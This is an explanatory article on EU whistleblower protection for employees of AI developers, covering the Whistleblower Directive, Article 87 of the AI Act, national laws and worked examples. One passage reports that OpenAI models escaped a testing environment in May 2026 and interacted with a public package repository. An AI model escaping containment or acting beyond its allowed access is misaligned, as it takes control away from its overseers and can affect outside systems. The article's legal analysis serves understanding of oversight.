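# Whistleblower protection for employees of AI developers under EU law

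## Whistleblowing at AI companies: the terms and the institutions

A whistleblower is someone who reports or discloses information about wrongdoing or danger that they learned through their work. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), this is typically an engineer, a safety researcher or a contractor who has seen a test result or a decision that the company has not made public. Whistleblowers can lose their jobs, their careers or company shares they have already earned. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has explicitly protected those who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The legal texts that provide this protection differ quite a lot in force, and the protection depends heavily on whether the whistleblower is reporting a breach of the law or a danger that is not illegal.

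### Why outsiders depend on staff

Before a company releases a model, its staff test whether it will help someone write malware or make a pathogen, for example, and whether it gets round its instructions. These evaluations run on the company's computers, and the company largely decides how much of the results to publish. Staff are also the first to learn of security flaws, and they know who objected to a release and how management responded. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they can't test a version the company shelved or read internal emails asking for more time to test.

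In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, Right to Warn, that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. The letter said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. In Europe that complaint is now partly out of date, because the AI Act obliges companies to document their models and lets a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, demand the documents. But the Office still learns much of what it knows from the companies. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with them as the Office's first tool of choice. In these dialogues the Office hears from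 people the company sends, whereas a whistleblower can tell it which document to ask for. The Commission gives much the same reason for opening its own channel for insiders, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whose page describes whistleblowers as a source of information on violations that might otherwise go undetected.

It is harder to say how much whistleblowers would reveal at AI companies, since the available figures come from other industries. Ganz and Koch (2026), two advocates of stronger protection, cite a finding in their guide *AI Whistleblowing Law* that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud, against 16.5% for internal audits. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the EU rules for potential whistleblowers, point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. These figures are good evidence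 that staff see what auditors miss, but weaker evidence that whistleblowing would produce similar results in AI. Fraud is plainly illegal and leaves financial records to check, whereas an engineer who thinks her company's test for dangerous capabilities was too easy is making a technical judgement with which her colleagues may disagree.

### The terms

The main EU law on whistleblower protection is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), commonly called the Whistleblower Directive. Its term for a whistleblower is "reporting person", which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "whistleblower" because it covers people who report information about breaches of law but not those who report only a danger.

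Retaliation is any act or omission, prompted by a report, that causes the reporter unjustified harm, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the failure to renew a contract. It can be hard to establish that the report prompted the harm, because a company may dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated reasons, such as poor work, or claim to have done so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute of this sort. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to anything she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, so the outcome of such disputes depends heavily on whether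 the employee or the company has to prove the motive.

A whistleblower can report in three ways. Internal reporting stays within the whistleblower's organisation. External reporting goes to a public authority competent to act on the matter. Public disclosure makes the information available to everyone, for example through the press. Suppose an engineer discovers that hundreds of people could copy the weights of her company's best model, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. She can tell the head of security, the AI Office or a newspaper. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive lets her choose freely between the company and the authority, or go to both at once. The law protects her for going to the newspaper only under certain conditions.

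Contracts can block these routes, or appear to. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, and companies have ordinary reasons for wanting one, such as protecting source code, customer data and unreleased products. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. A former employee who writes that the tests in her old company's published safety report are weak has revealed nothing confidential, but she may still have broken a non-disparagement agreement.

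Such a contract often has power over employees because of their vested equity, the company shares or share-like units they have already earned. AI companies pay a large part of salaries in equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. While a company remains private, employees usually cannot sell their shares without its cooperation, so it keeps leverage over them after they leave. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that the company backed down once the press took an interest.

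### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. It also places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The legal definition, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers providers of both paid and free models. The most capable of these models count as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their providers have extra safety duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists biological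 and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over AI among these risks.

The AI Office supervises these providers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not punish breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine a model, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers matter to a whistleblower as much as protection does, because a report achieves little if the authority that receives it has no power over the company.

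### A directive, a regulation and a code

Whistleblowers at AI companies have to deal with three kinds of instrument.

| | Whistleblower Directive | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | EU directive | EU regulation | Voluntary code |
| Whom it binds | Member states, which must pass national laws | Companies and authorities, directly | No one by law; providers sign by choice |
| Who enforces it | National courts and authorities, under national law | The AI Office for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for other AI systems | No one directly; the AI Office enforces the AI Act duties behind it |

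An EU regulation is law in every member state as it stands. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, ends with the usual statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A company in Dublin therefore has to obey the AI Act even though the Irish parliament never passed it.

A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve by passing its own law, a step known as transposition. An employee who loses her job in Paris therefore relies on the French whistleblower law, and a colleague in Dublin relies on the Irish one. The two laws can differ as long as neither falls below the Directive's minimum. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the main rules. Koivula and Koch report that all of them had passed a law by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission review had found faults in several of these laws, including in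 which reports they covered and how they protected people against retaliation. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice over a faulty law, but that can take years, so it offers little help to someone who has just been dismissed.

The Code of Practice binds only those who sign it. Providers of general-purpose models can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and providers that don't sign must show this another way. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. The Code addresses whistleblowing in a measure that treats non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture. A company that signs and then ignores this measure does not break the law by doing so, but it gives the AI Office a reason to examine more closely whether it meets its duties under the Act.

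Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page, is a single sentence that applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The rules an AI company must follow are the same across the EU, but the protection for an employee who reports a breach comes in 27 national versions.

### Breach and danger

A security engineer at an AI company reports a breach if she discloses that its most capable model is poorly protected against theft, because inadequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk violates Article 55 of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch use this case as their example of a report that an employee could safely make. A researcher at the same company might instead warn that the next model will be beyond anyone's ability to control and that the company is moving too fast, although it has done everything the rules require. The researcher may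 be right, and this warning of danger may be more important than the engineer's report, but the Directive protects the researcher only if the danger can be connected to a rule.

The reported conduct must relate to a rule, but the connection can be fairly loose. The European Union's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the object or purpose of the rules as well as conduct that is plainly unlawful, so a company can commit a breach even if it keeps to the letter of a rule. The whistleblower does not have to be correct, if she had reasonable grounds for believing that her information was true.

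The employees who signed Right to Warn thought whistleblower law at the time had a basic flaw. They wrote that it protected people who reported illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet ...". Two years later, Ganz and Koch make the same argument about US law, that nobody can report a violation where no law applies. They would protect warnings of danger to public health and safety whatever the cause, and a few US states already have a roughly similar standard.

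The narrower approach has some merit, because a breach gives judges a standard to apply and authorities something to act on. People who work on the same model sincerely disagree about how dangerous it is, and a law that protected every sincere warning would also protect an employee who gave away trade secrets on a hunch. Ganz and Koch would guard against that by asking whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same position, would have believed the same thing. That test is sensible for a cracked bridge, but it probably filters out less in AI, where well-informed people hold very different views of the risk.

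The AI Act has moved the line between the two categories. Providers of models with systemic risk now have a legal duty to assess and mitigate that risk, so a company that sees a serious danger and does nothing may be in breach. A fair part of what the signatories feared in 2024 therefore now falls under a legal rule, at least in the EU, though how much depends on how much mitigation the AI Office and the courts come to demand. Koivula and Koch also note that it is unclear whether a report about risks that arise only from internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model, would qualify for protection. This uncertainty is awkward because internal deployment is where staff's knowledge most exceeds that of outsiders.

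Whether a problem is a breach or only a danger can also depend on when it is found. The European Union's 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, and those for recruitment tools now start on 2 December 2027. An engineer might find in 2026 that her company's CV-sorting product has none of the risk controls that the Act will require. At that point she has found only a danger, unless the product also breaks an older law that the Directive covers, such as data protection law. From December 2027 the same discovery could be a breach. The amendment did not change the date on which whistleblower protection itself began.

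The employee therefore has to make a legal judgment before she reports. She qualifies for protection only if she already has reasonable grounds to believe that what she reports falls within the scope of the Directive.

### Dates

- **23 October 2019:** The EU adopts the Whistleblower Directive.
- **May 2024:** The press reveals the exit agreements that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign.
- **4 June 2024:** Thirteen current and former AI company employees publish the Right to Warn letter.
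- **July 2025:** The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models appears.
- **24 November 2025:** The Commission announces the AI Office's whistleblower tool, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*.
- **2 August 2026:** The Whistleblower Directive starts to cover reports of AI Act breaches.

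## The EU Whistleblower Directive

Before 2019, whistleblower protection in the EU depended on the country and often on the industry. Only eight member states had a comprehensive law, according to Nowers and Terracol's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026). EU rules covered a few sectors, such as financial services and transport safety, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU*. In a 2017 EU survey, 81% of people who had experienced or witnessed corruption had not reported it, mainly because they feared retaliation. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, cites that figure in its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026).

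The Directive replaced this patchwork with a common minimum standard. Its protection depends on who the employee is, what she reports, what she had reason to believe and where she reports it. If she meets the conditions on all four, her employer may not punish her for reporting, and if it dismisses her, it must justify the dismissal in court. Otherwise, she has only whatever protection her country's law adds.

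### Who qualifies

Almost everyone who works for or with an AI company meets the first condition. Article 4 of the Directive covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people working under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. This includes a freelancer who tests a model's safeguards before release and someone at an outsourcing firm who labels training data. Former staff qualify if they report what they learned while working there, and job applicants if they report what they learned while applying, for example from an interviewer who mentions that the company deletes unfavourable test results.

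Protection against retaliation also covers people and firms connected to the whistleblower, including colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, companies that she owns or works for, and "facilitators", who help her report in a work-related context. A facilitator must be a human being, so an organisation that advises whistleblowers has no guaranteed protection. Nowers and Terracol count this among the Directive's gaps.

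The Directive does not protect a customer who notices at home that a chatbot reveals other users' messages, even if she is a software engineer, because she did not learn of this through her work.

### Which breaches count

It is harder to tell whether the directive covers the subject of a report. Article 2 lists ten fields: public procurement; financial services and money laundering; product safety; transport safety; the environment; nuclear safety; food safety and animal welfare; public health; consumer protection; and privacy, personal data and network security. It also includes breaches that harm the EU's finances and breaches of internal market rules, such as competition law.

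In the ten fields, the breach must also fall under an EU law listed in the Directive's annex. Legislators have extended the annex several times, for instance to crypto-assets in 2023 and fluorinated gases in 2024. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive has also covered breaches of that Act since August 2026. Some of the older fields already applied to AI companies. For example, an engineer who found in 2024 that her company was training a model on customers' private messages without a legal basis could report a breach of data protection law.

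Article 5 covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal breaches, so an employee does not need to have seen a completed breach before reporting. The breach can also be at another organisation that she deals with through her job. For example, an employee of an outside testing firm can report the AI developer whose model she tests.

Bullying, unpaid overtime and breaches of purely national law mostly fall outside the Directive's list. Article 2(2) lets member states extend protection beyond it, and a large majority have done so, according to the European Commission's review of the national laws, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024). About half added particular areas of national law, such as corruption or other serious offences.

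*The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026), by the human rights organisation Just Access, describes a Hungarian case that shows how much the Directive's list of fields can leave out. In July 2025 Bence Szabó, a senior police cybercrime investigator, began to suspect that an intelligence agency was using a child abuse investigation as cover to get into the computer systems of Tisza, then the main opposition party. His superiors rejected or ignored his warnings, and in March 2026 he went public in a video interview. His employer dismissed him before he could resign, and he then faced criminal proceedings on suspicion of abuse of office. Just Access concludes that the Directive did not cover his report, despite the gravity of the alleged wrongdoing, because abuse of state power is not among the listed fields.

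### Reasonable grounds

Article 6 protects whistleblowers only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. As the European Commission stresses, their motives don't matter. An engineer who reports a breach partly to embarrass a manager who passed her over for promotion has the same protection as one who acts from conscience.

The second belief makes the list of fields somewhat less restrictive. An engineer who reasonably thinks that EU product safety law covers her company's home robot keeps her protection even if a court later decides that it doesn't. But the Directive's definitions do not include "reasonable grounds", so national courts have to decide how much law an engineer should have looked up before reporting.

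People who knowingly report false information have no protection, and Article 23 requires member states to penalise them and to provide for compensation for the damage. Under Article 22, the people they accuse keep the presumption of innocence and the right to defend themselves.

### The company or an authority

Article 8 obliges private organisations with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel for reports. The company can run it or pay an outside firm to do so. Article 9 sets the procedure:

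- The channel must keep the reporter's identity confidential and shut out unauthorised staff.
- The company must acknowledge the report within seven days.
- An impartial person or department must follow it up diligently.
- The company must give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

If an employee reports on 1 March, she should receive an acknowledgement by 8 March and feedback by 8 June. "Feedback" means telling her what the company has done or plans to do, and why. A company can therefore meet the deadline by replying that it investigated and found nothing wrong.

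An employee does not have to report internally first, because Article 10 lets her go straight to a public authority. Article 7 requires governments to encourage internal reporting, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. Like the company, the authority must acknowledge her report within seven days. It must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If the report falls outside its remit, Article 11 requires it to forward the report securely to the right authority and tell her. Under Article 6(4), she can also report to an EU body, such as the Commission, on the same terms.

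Both the company and the authority must keep a whistleblower's name from everyone except the staff who handle reports, unless the whistleblower agrees or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. Member states decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. A person who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as other whistleblowers.

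The formal channels create a problem for safety researchers at AI companies, whose job is to find faults and who usually report them in a meeting or an email to a manager. *Raising the Floor*, a comparison of all 27 national laws by the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation, calls this "duty speech". In most member states, the law protects duty speech only if it goes through the prescribed channel. A company could therefore sideline a researcher after she raises a fault in a meeting, and she might have no protected report to point to. She can reduce that risk by also sending the finding through the formal channel, though few people would think to do so for a routine finding.

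Some multinationals would prefer a single hotline at headquarters, and a few member states allow this for corporate groups. The European Commission considers it contrary to the Directive, which allows only companies with 50 to 249 workers to share resources for receiving and investigating reports. On the Commission's reading, a Californian AI developer's Irish subsidiary with 300 employees needs its own reporting channel.

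### Going public

Article 15 protects public disclosure in a few situations. The most straightforward is when the whistleblower has reported to an authority, with or without telling her company first, and nobody took appropriate action by the three- or six-month deadline. An employee who has told only her company and got no answer does not yet meet this condition.

An employee can disclose a breach publicly without first reporting it to the authority if she has reasonable grounds to believe that it may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is involved in the breach.

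Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Friday without the safeguards the law requires, although its own tests show that the model gives usable help with making a pathogen. An employee who goes to the press on Wednesday has a good argument that the danger is imminent and the damage would be irreversible. A colleague who privately sends the same evidence to an independent research institute probably has no protection under the Directive, because she has neither reported to an authority nor made anything public.

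Some countries have separate constitutional or press laws for people who talk to journalists, and Article 15(2) leaves those in place. Others provide less protection than the Directive requires. According to Just Access, Hungarian law protects internal and external reports but not disclosures through the media, so Szabó's interview would have been unprotected even if its subject matter had qualified.

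### What the protection consists of

Article 19 bans every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists fifteen groups of examples. They include dismissal, demotion and pay cuts, but also bad references, harm to someone's reputation on social media, and referral to a psychiatrist. Industry-wide blacklisting is also listed, and is a serious threat in a field with only a handful of leading employers. The list does not mention vested equity, but cancelling it because of a report would probably count as "financial loss", which is listed.

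Article 21 protects whistleblowers from lawsuits. A person who reports in accordance with the Directive does not breach any duty of confidentiality or incur liability for the report, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. She can rely on this protection to seek dismissal of claims for defamation, breach of copyright or breach of secrecy. An engineer reporting that her company hid failed tests can therefore hand over the test results despite her non-disclosure agreement, but she would struggle to show reasonable grounds for believing that she also needed to hand over the model's source code.

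If a report contains trade secrets and meets the Directive's conditions, EU trade secrets law also treats the disclosure as lawful. Article 16 forbids the authority that receives the report to use or reveal the secrets beyond what it needs to follow up.

The immunity also covers how a whistleblower got the information, unless she committed a separate crime to obtain it. She is normally protected if she copied a document that she could open as part of her job, but she may still be prosecuted under national law if she broke into a colleague's account.

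Article 24 requires member states to ensure that no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" waives or limits the Directive's rights. This includes agreements to settle future disputes by private arbitration. The rule would apply to exit agreements of the kind OpenAI used until 2024, where EU law governs them. But it voids a clause only as far as the clause blocks a protected report. Article 24 does not protect a former employee who signs a non-disparagement agreement and then calls the company's management reckless without reporting a breach.

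Member states must penalise anyone who retaliates against whistleblowers, obstructs their reports, brings vexatious lawsuits against them or reveals their identity. Article 23 requires the penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no amounts. Member states must also give whistleblowers access to free independent advice, legal aid in some proceedings, temporary relief while a case is pending and full compensation. Member states may provide financial assistance and psychological support, but are not required to.

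### A dismissal in court

Article 21(5) determines who must prove the motive for a dismissal. Suppose Clara tests models for dangerous capabilities at an AI company. On 2 March she reports through the internal channel that a manager removed two failed tests from the safety documents meant for the AI Office. On 20 April the company dismisses her, citing poor performance, and she sues.

Clara has to establish that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, so she produces the company's acknowledgement of her report and the letter of dismissal. The court must then presume that the company dismissed her in retaliation, and the company has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". It may well win if it can show that Clara had a poor review in December and that it dismissed two colleagues with the same rating, but it will probably lose if her reviews were good until March and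 the first complaint about her work came a week after her report. Without the presumption, Clara would have to prove what her manager was thinking, and most of the evidence would be in the company's emails.

The weak point in Article 21(5) is the phrase "duly justified grounds". Suppose the company searched Clara's laptop after her report and found that she had once broken its rules by copying work files to a private device. That breach is a genuine ground for discipline, and a court that reads the phrase loosely could accept it. The European Commission reads the rule more strictly and says the employer must prove that the measure "was not linked in any way to the reporting". On that reading the company loses, because her report was its only reason for searching the laptop. The Government Accountability Project found that some national laws allow the looser result. The Commission's reading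 makes better sense of the presumption, since a company that looks hard enough can find something against almost anyone. But the wording of Article 21(5) does not settle which reading is correct, and many national laws simply copy it.

### Exclusions

Article 3 leaves national security to the member states. It also preserves the rules on criminal procedure, classified information, legal and medical privilege, and the secrecy of judges' deliberations. The Directive's immunity for breaking confidentiality does not override these rules. An engineer who adapts a model for an army under a secret contract therefore cannot rely on the Directive to disclose classified documents, and an AI company's outside lawyer cannot rely on it to reveal the confidential advice she gave about the AI Act.

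Many national laws exclude more than the directive allows. The European Commission found problems with the security exclusion in about half of the member states, some of which exclude all information related to national security, even when it concerns a field listed in the directive. Most member states had also transposed the exemptions for privilege and judicial secrecy incorrectly, in some cases by extending them to professional secrecy in general. An AI company with military customers would benefit from a broad reading of these exclusions.

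### Twenty-seven national laws

Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had notified the Commission of complete laws by the deadline of December 2021. The Commission opened proceedings against the other 24 states the following month and later took six of them to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court ruled against Poland in April 2024 and fined the other five in March 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Failure to fulfil obligations*, 2025). Germany had to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Luxembourg €375,000, and Estonia €500,000 plus €1,500 for each further day without a law. Germany blamed its 2021 elections and a long parliamentary procedure, but the Court applied its usual rule that a state's domestic difficulties do not excuse a failure to comply (eucrim, *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties*).

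Those fines were for passing laws late, but faults in the laws themselves may do more harm to whistleblowers, because they are hard to see from the Directive's text. The European Commission's 2024 review found that several states require people to report internally first, or allow direct reports to an authority only in special circumstances. A few appear to consider the whistleblower's motives. Several make Clara's case harder, for example by requiring the whistleblower to produce initial evidence of retaliation. Several attach extra conditions, such as good faith, to the immunity for breaking confidentiality, or do not extend it to public disclosures. An employee who follows the Directive exactly can therefore still lose under her national law, because she generally cannot enforce a directive against a private employer.

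The Government Accountability Project scored the 27 national laws against 20 standards. The average was 14.2 out of 20, and all scores fell between 10 and 18. The laws do best on who qualifies for protection and what employers may not do, and worst on what a whistleblower needs to win a case and recover losses.

| Standard | Net compliance across the 27 laws |
|---|---|
| Range of people covered | 94.4% |
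| Breadth of the ban on retaliation | 90.7% |
| Ban on gag clauses | 88.9% |
| Public disclosure on the Directive's conditions | 87.0% |
| Temporary relief during a case | 55.6% |
| Full compensation | 50.0% |
| Reversed burden of proof | 40.7% |
| Reports made as part of the job | 14.8% |

A low score does not always mean that a country has broken EU law, because some of the standards go beyond the Directive. The study also assessed only the texts of laws, not how courts apply them.

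There is less evidence about how the Directive works in practice. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises two studies. One, by Transparency International, found that maximum penalties mean little when authorities rarely impose them, and that penalties across the EU range from €15 to €1 million. The other, by the VoiceGuard project, drew on interviews with 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals in six countries. It described internal channels as "compliance theatre" and found that employers often tried to discredit whistleblowers before looking into their reports. In Luxembourg, though, 60% of respondents felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. Because the study included so few whistleblowers, that gap may reflect a handful of individual cases.

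Nowers and Terracol write that internal reporting channels have become much more common and that some countries have seen real increases in reports. Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have amended the laws that first implemented the directive, partly because of pressure from the Commission or conditions on EU funds. But the Commission had brought no case over the content of a national law by April 2026, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026).

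### The critics and the evaluation

Many of the organisations that the EESC consulted consider the list of fields too narrow. In its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, the EESC warns that tying protection to particular areas of EU law can create legal uncertainty and discourage people from reporting. The EU can legislate only within its powers, which explains why the directive doesn't cover breaches of purely national law, but not why an employee should have to check whether a given EU law appears in the annex. A few member states protect reports of any breach of EU law, which suggests that this simpler rule is workable.

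The Government Accountability Project worries that an internal channel can alert a dishonest company to evidence against it, giving the company time to hide the evidence and discredit the whistleblower. The Directive addresses this by letting whistleblowers report directly to an authority. This is a good remedy where national law allows it, but the objection still applies in member states that require internal reporting first.

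Critics also complain that the remedies are too weak and too slow. The Directive does not require companies to reinstate whistleblowers, and Nowers and Terracol note that several states have used their discretion over compensation to limit it. Temporary relief could help someone who cannot wait years for a judgment, but it is one of the weaker parts of the national laws.

Employers object mainly to the cost. The EESC found that small firms often lack the money and expertise to run an internal reporting channel well, and it recommends exploring channels shared across a sector. Nowers and Terracol expect business groups to ask that channels be required only at firms with at least 250 workers, up from 50. That would save small firms some paperwork, but an AI start-up with 200 staff can build a powerful model, and its employees would lose the right to a confidential internal channel with deadlines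 for responding to reports.

The Commission has been evaluating the Directive since 2025 and can propose amendments based on the results. Article 27 required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025, but it later promised the report by the end of 2026. It held a public consultation from January to April 2026. On 27 November, experts from all 27 member states met in Brussels to discuss the preliminary findings of the supporting study, as Slovenia's anti-corruption authority reports in *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*.

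Several of the Directive's strongest supporters oppose amending it. Marie Terracol of Transparency International argues in *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* that governments should close the gaps in their national laws "instead of reopening the Directive". She and Nowers fear that a revision would be more likely to weaken the text than repair it, because the EU is trying to reduce burdens on business. National laws do cause most of the problems, and the Commission can already challenge them in court. But enforcement alone cannot widen the list of fields covered or require companies to reinstate whistleblowers, and a clear definition of "duly justified grounds" would be easier to get from legislators than from 27 sets of courts.

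## Article 87 of the AI Act: AI breaches come under the Directive

The EU extended the Whistleblower Directive to artificial intelligence through Article 87 of the AI Act, without amending the Directive's text. Under the article, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to "the protection of persons reporting such infringements". Under recital 172, which explains the article but is not legally binding, people who report infringements of the Act "should be protected under the Union law".

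The Directive uses the word "breaches", which includes conduct that keeps to the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. A court that applies the Directive has to apply its definitions too, so a company would have a weak argument that Article 87 covers only outright infringements.

### The year without explicit protection

Article 113 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) sets different start dates for the AI Act's provisions. The bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and anything Article 113 does not list separately from 2 August 2026. Chapter IX, which contains Article 87 and the AI Office's powers to demand documents and examine models, is not among the provisions listed as applying earlier. For a year, companies therefore had safety duties while employees who reported breaches of those duties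 had no explicit protection.

The Commission acknowledged this when it opened its reporting tool for insiders. According to eucrim, it warned that the Directive would not "automatically" protect reports of AI Act breaches until August 2026. The qualification mattered, because some problems at AI companies also break older laws that the Directive's annex already listed:

- Consumer law bans misleading advertising. An employee could report that her company promoted a chatbot as safe for children after it had failed the company's own tests.
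- Data protection law requires companies to notify the authorities of serious leaks of personal data. An engineer could report that managers had kept quiet about a leak of users' conversations.
- Product safety law covers toys, so a contractor could report that a talking doll with a language model inside told children how to light the stove.
- Network security law covers certain sectors, including cloud computing. An employee of a developer that also sold cloud services could report badly protected servers, but the theft of a model from a company outside those sectors was a poor fit.

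None of these laws requires a company to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon, or whether people could lose control of it. Nobody could safely rely on the Directive's coverage of "breaches relating to the internal market" either. The AI Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise that market, so a lawyer could have argued that employees could report any breach of the Act from the day the relevant rule applied. But that argument would also bring in most EU product law and make the annex largely redundant.

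In May 2026, during this gap, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has since admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the AI Act. The duty to submit it was already in force, but an employee in the EU who pointed out the omission in June could not have relied on Article 87. She would probably be protected if she reported it today. The Directive covers past breaches and tests the whistleblower's beliefs at the time of reporting, so the date of her report should count, not the date of the incident.

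### What an employee can now report

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. The European Union's 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, added systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company can break these new bans without meaning to if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An engineer at an image-generation company could therefore report that a widely known prompt reliably makes its system undress real people in photographs, and that her managers shelved the filter that would have prevented this.

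Under Article 50, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. An employee could report that a telephone agent launched in September tells callers it is human. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* explains that providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. An employee who complained in October that an older image generator left its pictures unmarked was therefore not yet describing a breach, but the same complaint made now would describe one. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but the duties behind it bind everyone, including employers that haven't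 signed.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. A data engineer could report that the published summary leaves out a large collection of pirated books, an omission that outsiders could not easily detect.

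Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk, contains the duties that most closely match the concerns of the Right to Warn signatories. Providers must test these models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. For example, an evaluator could report that her company tested whether last year's model would help with chemical weapons and presented the results as the new model's.

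Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft. An employee could disclose that managers recorded the hacking of a customer's hospital network as an ordinary software bug, or that former contractors can still copy the model's weights. Insiders may be able to add most on incident reporting. In October 2026, the independent experts who advise the AI Office raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report.

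### The missing line in the annex

The EU had already extended the Directive to another digital law, the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest online platforms. That Act has an article much like Article 87. It also amended the Directive's annex, which now lists the Act under privacy and network security.

The AI Act did only the first of these things. Its full title lists nine other laws that it amends, but not the Directive. The European Union's consolidated text of the Directive from December 2024, six months after the AI Act's adoption, lists six amending laws, and the AI Act is not one of them. The Digital Omnibus could have fixed this, but its title lists only three amended laws: the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery. The omission is a little odd because, under the Directive's preamble, legislators should consider amending the annex whenever they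 adopt a law for which whistleblower protection is relevant.

The AI Act's missing entry in the Directive's annex hardly matters at EU level, because Article 87 has the same legal rank as the annex and its meaning is clear. It can matter in national courts, where an employee generally has to rely on national law against a private employer. If the national parliament defined protected reports by listing statutes by name, breaches of the AI Act as such are covered only from the day parliament adds the Act to the list.

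Suppose a company in such a country dismisses an engineer for reporting a breach of Article 55. She would argue that the court must treat the AI Act as part of the national list because it is a regulation and so applies directly. The company would reply that Article 87 only points to a directive, that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private firm, and that the national law doesn't mention AI. EU law requires judges to interpret national law in line with EU law as far as the national wording allows. A judge has some room to do this under a broad heading such as "product safety", but much less under a closed list of numbered statutes.

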